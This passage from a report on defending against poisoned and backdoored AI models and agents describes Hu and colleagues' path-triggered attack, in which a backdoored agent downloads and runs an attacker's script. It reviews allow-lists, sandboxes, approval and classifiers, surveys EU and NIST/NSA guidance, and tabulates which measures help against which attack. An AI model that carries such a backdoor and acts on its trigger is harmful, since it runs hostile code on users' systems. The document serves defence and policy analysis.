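An attacker can choose from a practically endless number of triggers, but a backdoored agent still has to act to cause damage. In Hu and colleagues' attack, the agent must contact the attacker's website, download a script and run it. Almost all the payloads their path-triggered models produced would have worked: a language model judged that 98.5% would download and run the script. Restrictions can interrupt the attack at several points:

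- **An allow-list** lets the agent contact only approved addresses. This blocks the download unless the attacker has put the script on an approved site, but it also blocks legitimate downloads until someone approves them.
- **A sandbox** separates the agent from the rest of the computer, so that a hostile script can reach less. The agent also can't reach files that somebody forgot to make available, which can make it less useful.
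- **Least privilege** means giving the agent only the access it needs for the task. A script can't steal passwords that the agent can't read.
- **Approval** makes the agent ask a person before it does something risky, such as running a downloaded script. It slows the work down, and people who see many requests may stop reading them.

User approval may be weakest against this attack. Some of the test requests asked for a remote setup script, so a user would expect the agent to download one and might approve the attacker's address without checking it. An allow-list depends less on the user's attention.

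Hu and colleagues recommend these restrictions but didn't test them against their backdoored models. They also suggest classifiers that check each action before the agent carries it out. A classifier doesn't need to detect the trigger, though it might misclassify a malicious download as normal setup work.

Removing the trigger from the input is less practical. Software could delete a string of rare characters if the defender knew what to look for, but a trigger can also be an ordinary file path, which is often necessary for the task. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) recommends treating models as untrusted parts of a system and designing applications to limit the harm from attacker-controlled output.

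These limits also help against prompt injection and ordinary mistakes, so they may be worth the trouble even if backdoors are rare. They do little about insecure code, which a sandboxed agent can write without breaking any rule. Such code becomes dangerous when someone uses it outside the sandbox, so the agent's code still needs a security check.

### What the law and official guidance ask for

The European Commission's *Article 15* page contains the EU AI Act's main provision on poisoning. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, those systems must have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pretrained components, such as a backdoor planted in a model that a company builds on. High-risk uses include some in recruitment and critical infrastructure, but a general shopping chatbot or coding assistant wouldn't normally be covered.

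Article 15 lets developers choose measures suited to the risk. It doesn't specify a test, a tolerable poison rate or a filter, though the Commission is to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. This flexibility makes sense while the technical evidence is so uncertain, but it makes it hard to tell what would count as compliance.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) analyses this provision together with Article 55, which contains cybersecurity rules for general-purpose models. It finds shortcomings in both and tries to connect the legal terms with machine learning research, partly to help the people writing technical standards.

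The guidance from NIST and from the NSA and its partners isn't legally binding. NIST concedes that detecting poison in a large training set may be very difficult. The NSA and its partners say it isn't yet practical to prescribe exact filtering methods for web-scale data. They advise organisations not to use such data if they can't check it properly, until there is a better system for establishing trust.

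The agencies also recommend that companies ask suppliers to certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. Because the certification covers only known problems, a supplier that never looked for poison could honestly give it. The agencies say suppliers should ideally also describe their filters and provide test results, which would be much more informative. A buyer could ask how many deliberately planted documents the filters caught and whether any test backdoors survived training.

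Some of the monitoring advice is poorly suited to detecting backdoors. The agencies suggest that abrupt, dramatic changes in a system's performance point to an attack, while slow changes more likely come from shifts in its input data. But a backdoor may not change performance until someone uses the trigger, and a planted brand preference may never change it dramatically.

### Which measures help against which attack?

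In the table, "tested" means researchers have measured the effect on this kind of attack or a close equivalent. "Plausible" means the measure should help but there is no direct evidence, and "ineffective" means it doesn't address the attack. The table omits test backdoors because they measure the risk without stopping an attack.

| Measure | Brand preference | Insecure code | Agent command |
|---|---|---|---|
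| Checksums | Plausible, only for files changed after listing | Plausible, only for files changed after listing | Plausible, only for files changed after listing |
| Random or delayed Wikipedia copies | Plausible, only for Wikipedia | Ineffective for public code projects | Plausible, only for Wikipedia |
| Removing comments or giving them less weight | Plausible | Ineffective for public code projects | Plausible |
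| Rewriting web pages before training | Tested, about two thirds of claims survived | Plausible if developers also rewrite code | Plausible, mainly for strange triggers |
| Accounts, rate limits and moderation on websites | Plausible | Ineffective for public code projects | Plausible |
| Clean post-training | Tested, with mixed results | Tested, the flaw often survived | Tested, with mixed results |
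| Static analysis | Ineffective | Tested, but disguised flaws can pass | Ineffective for commands run immediately |
| Ordinary human review | Plausible if people check other sources | Tested, most code generator users missed the flaws | Plausible |
| Tests with a company's own names and paths | Ineffective, as there is no trigger | Plausible | Plausible |
| Sandboxes, allow-lists and least privilege | Ineffective | Ineffective | Plausible |
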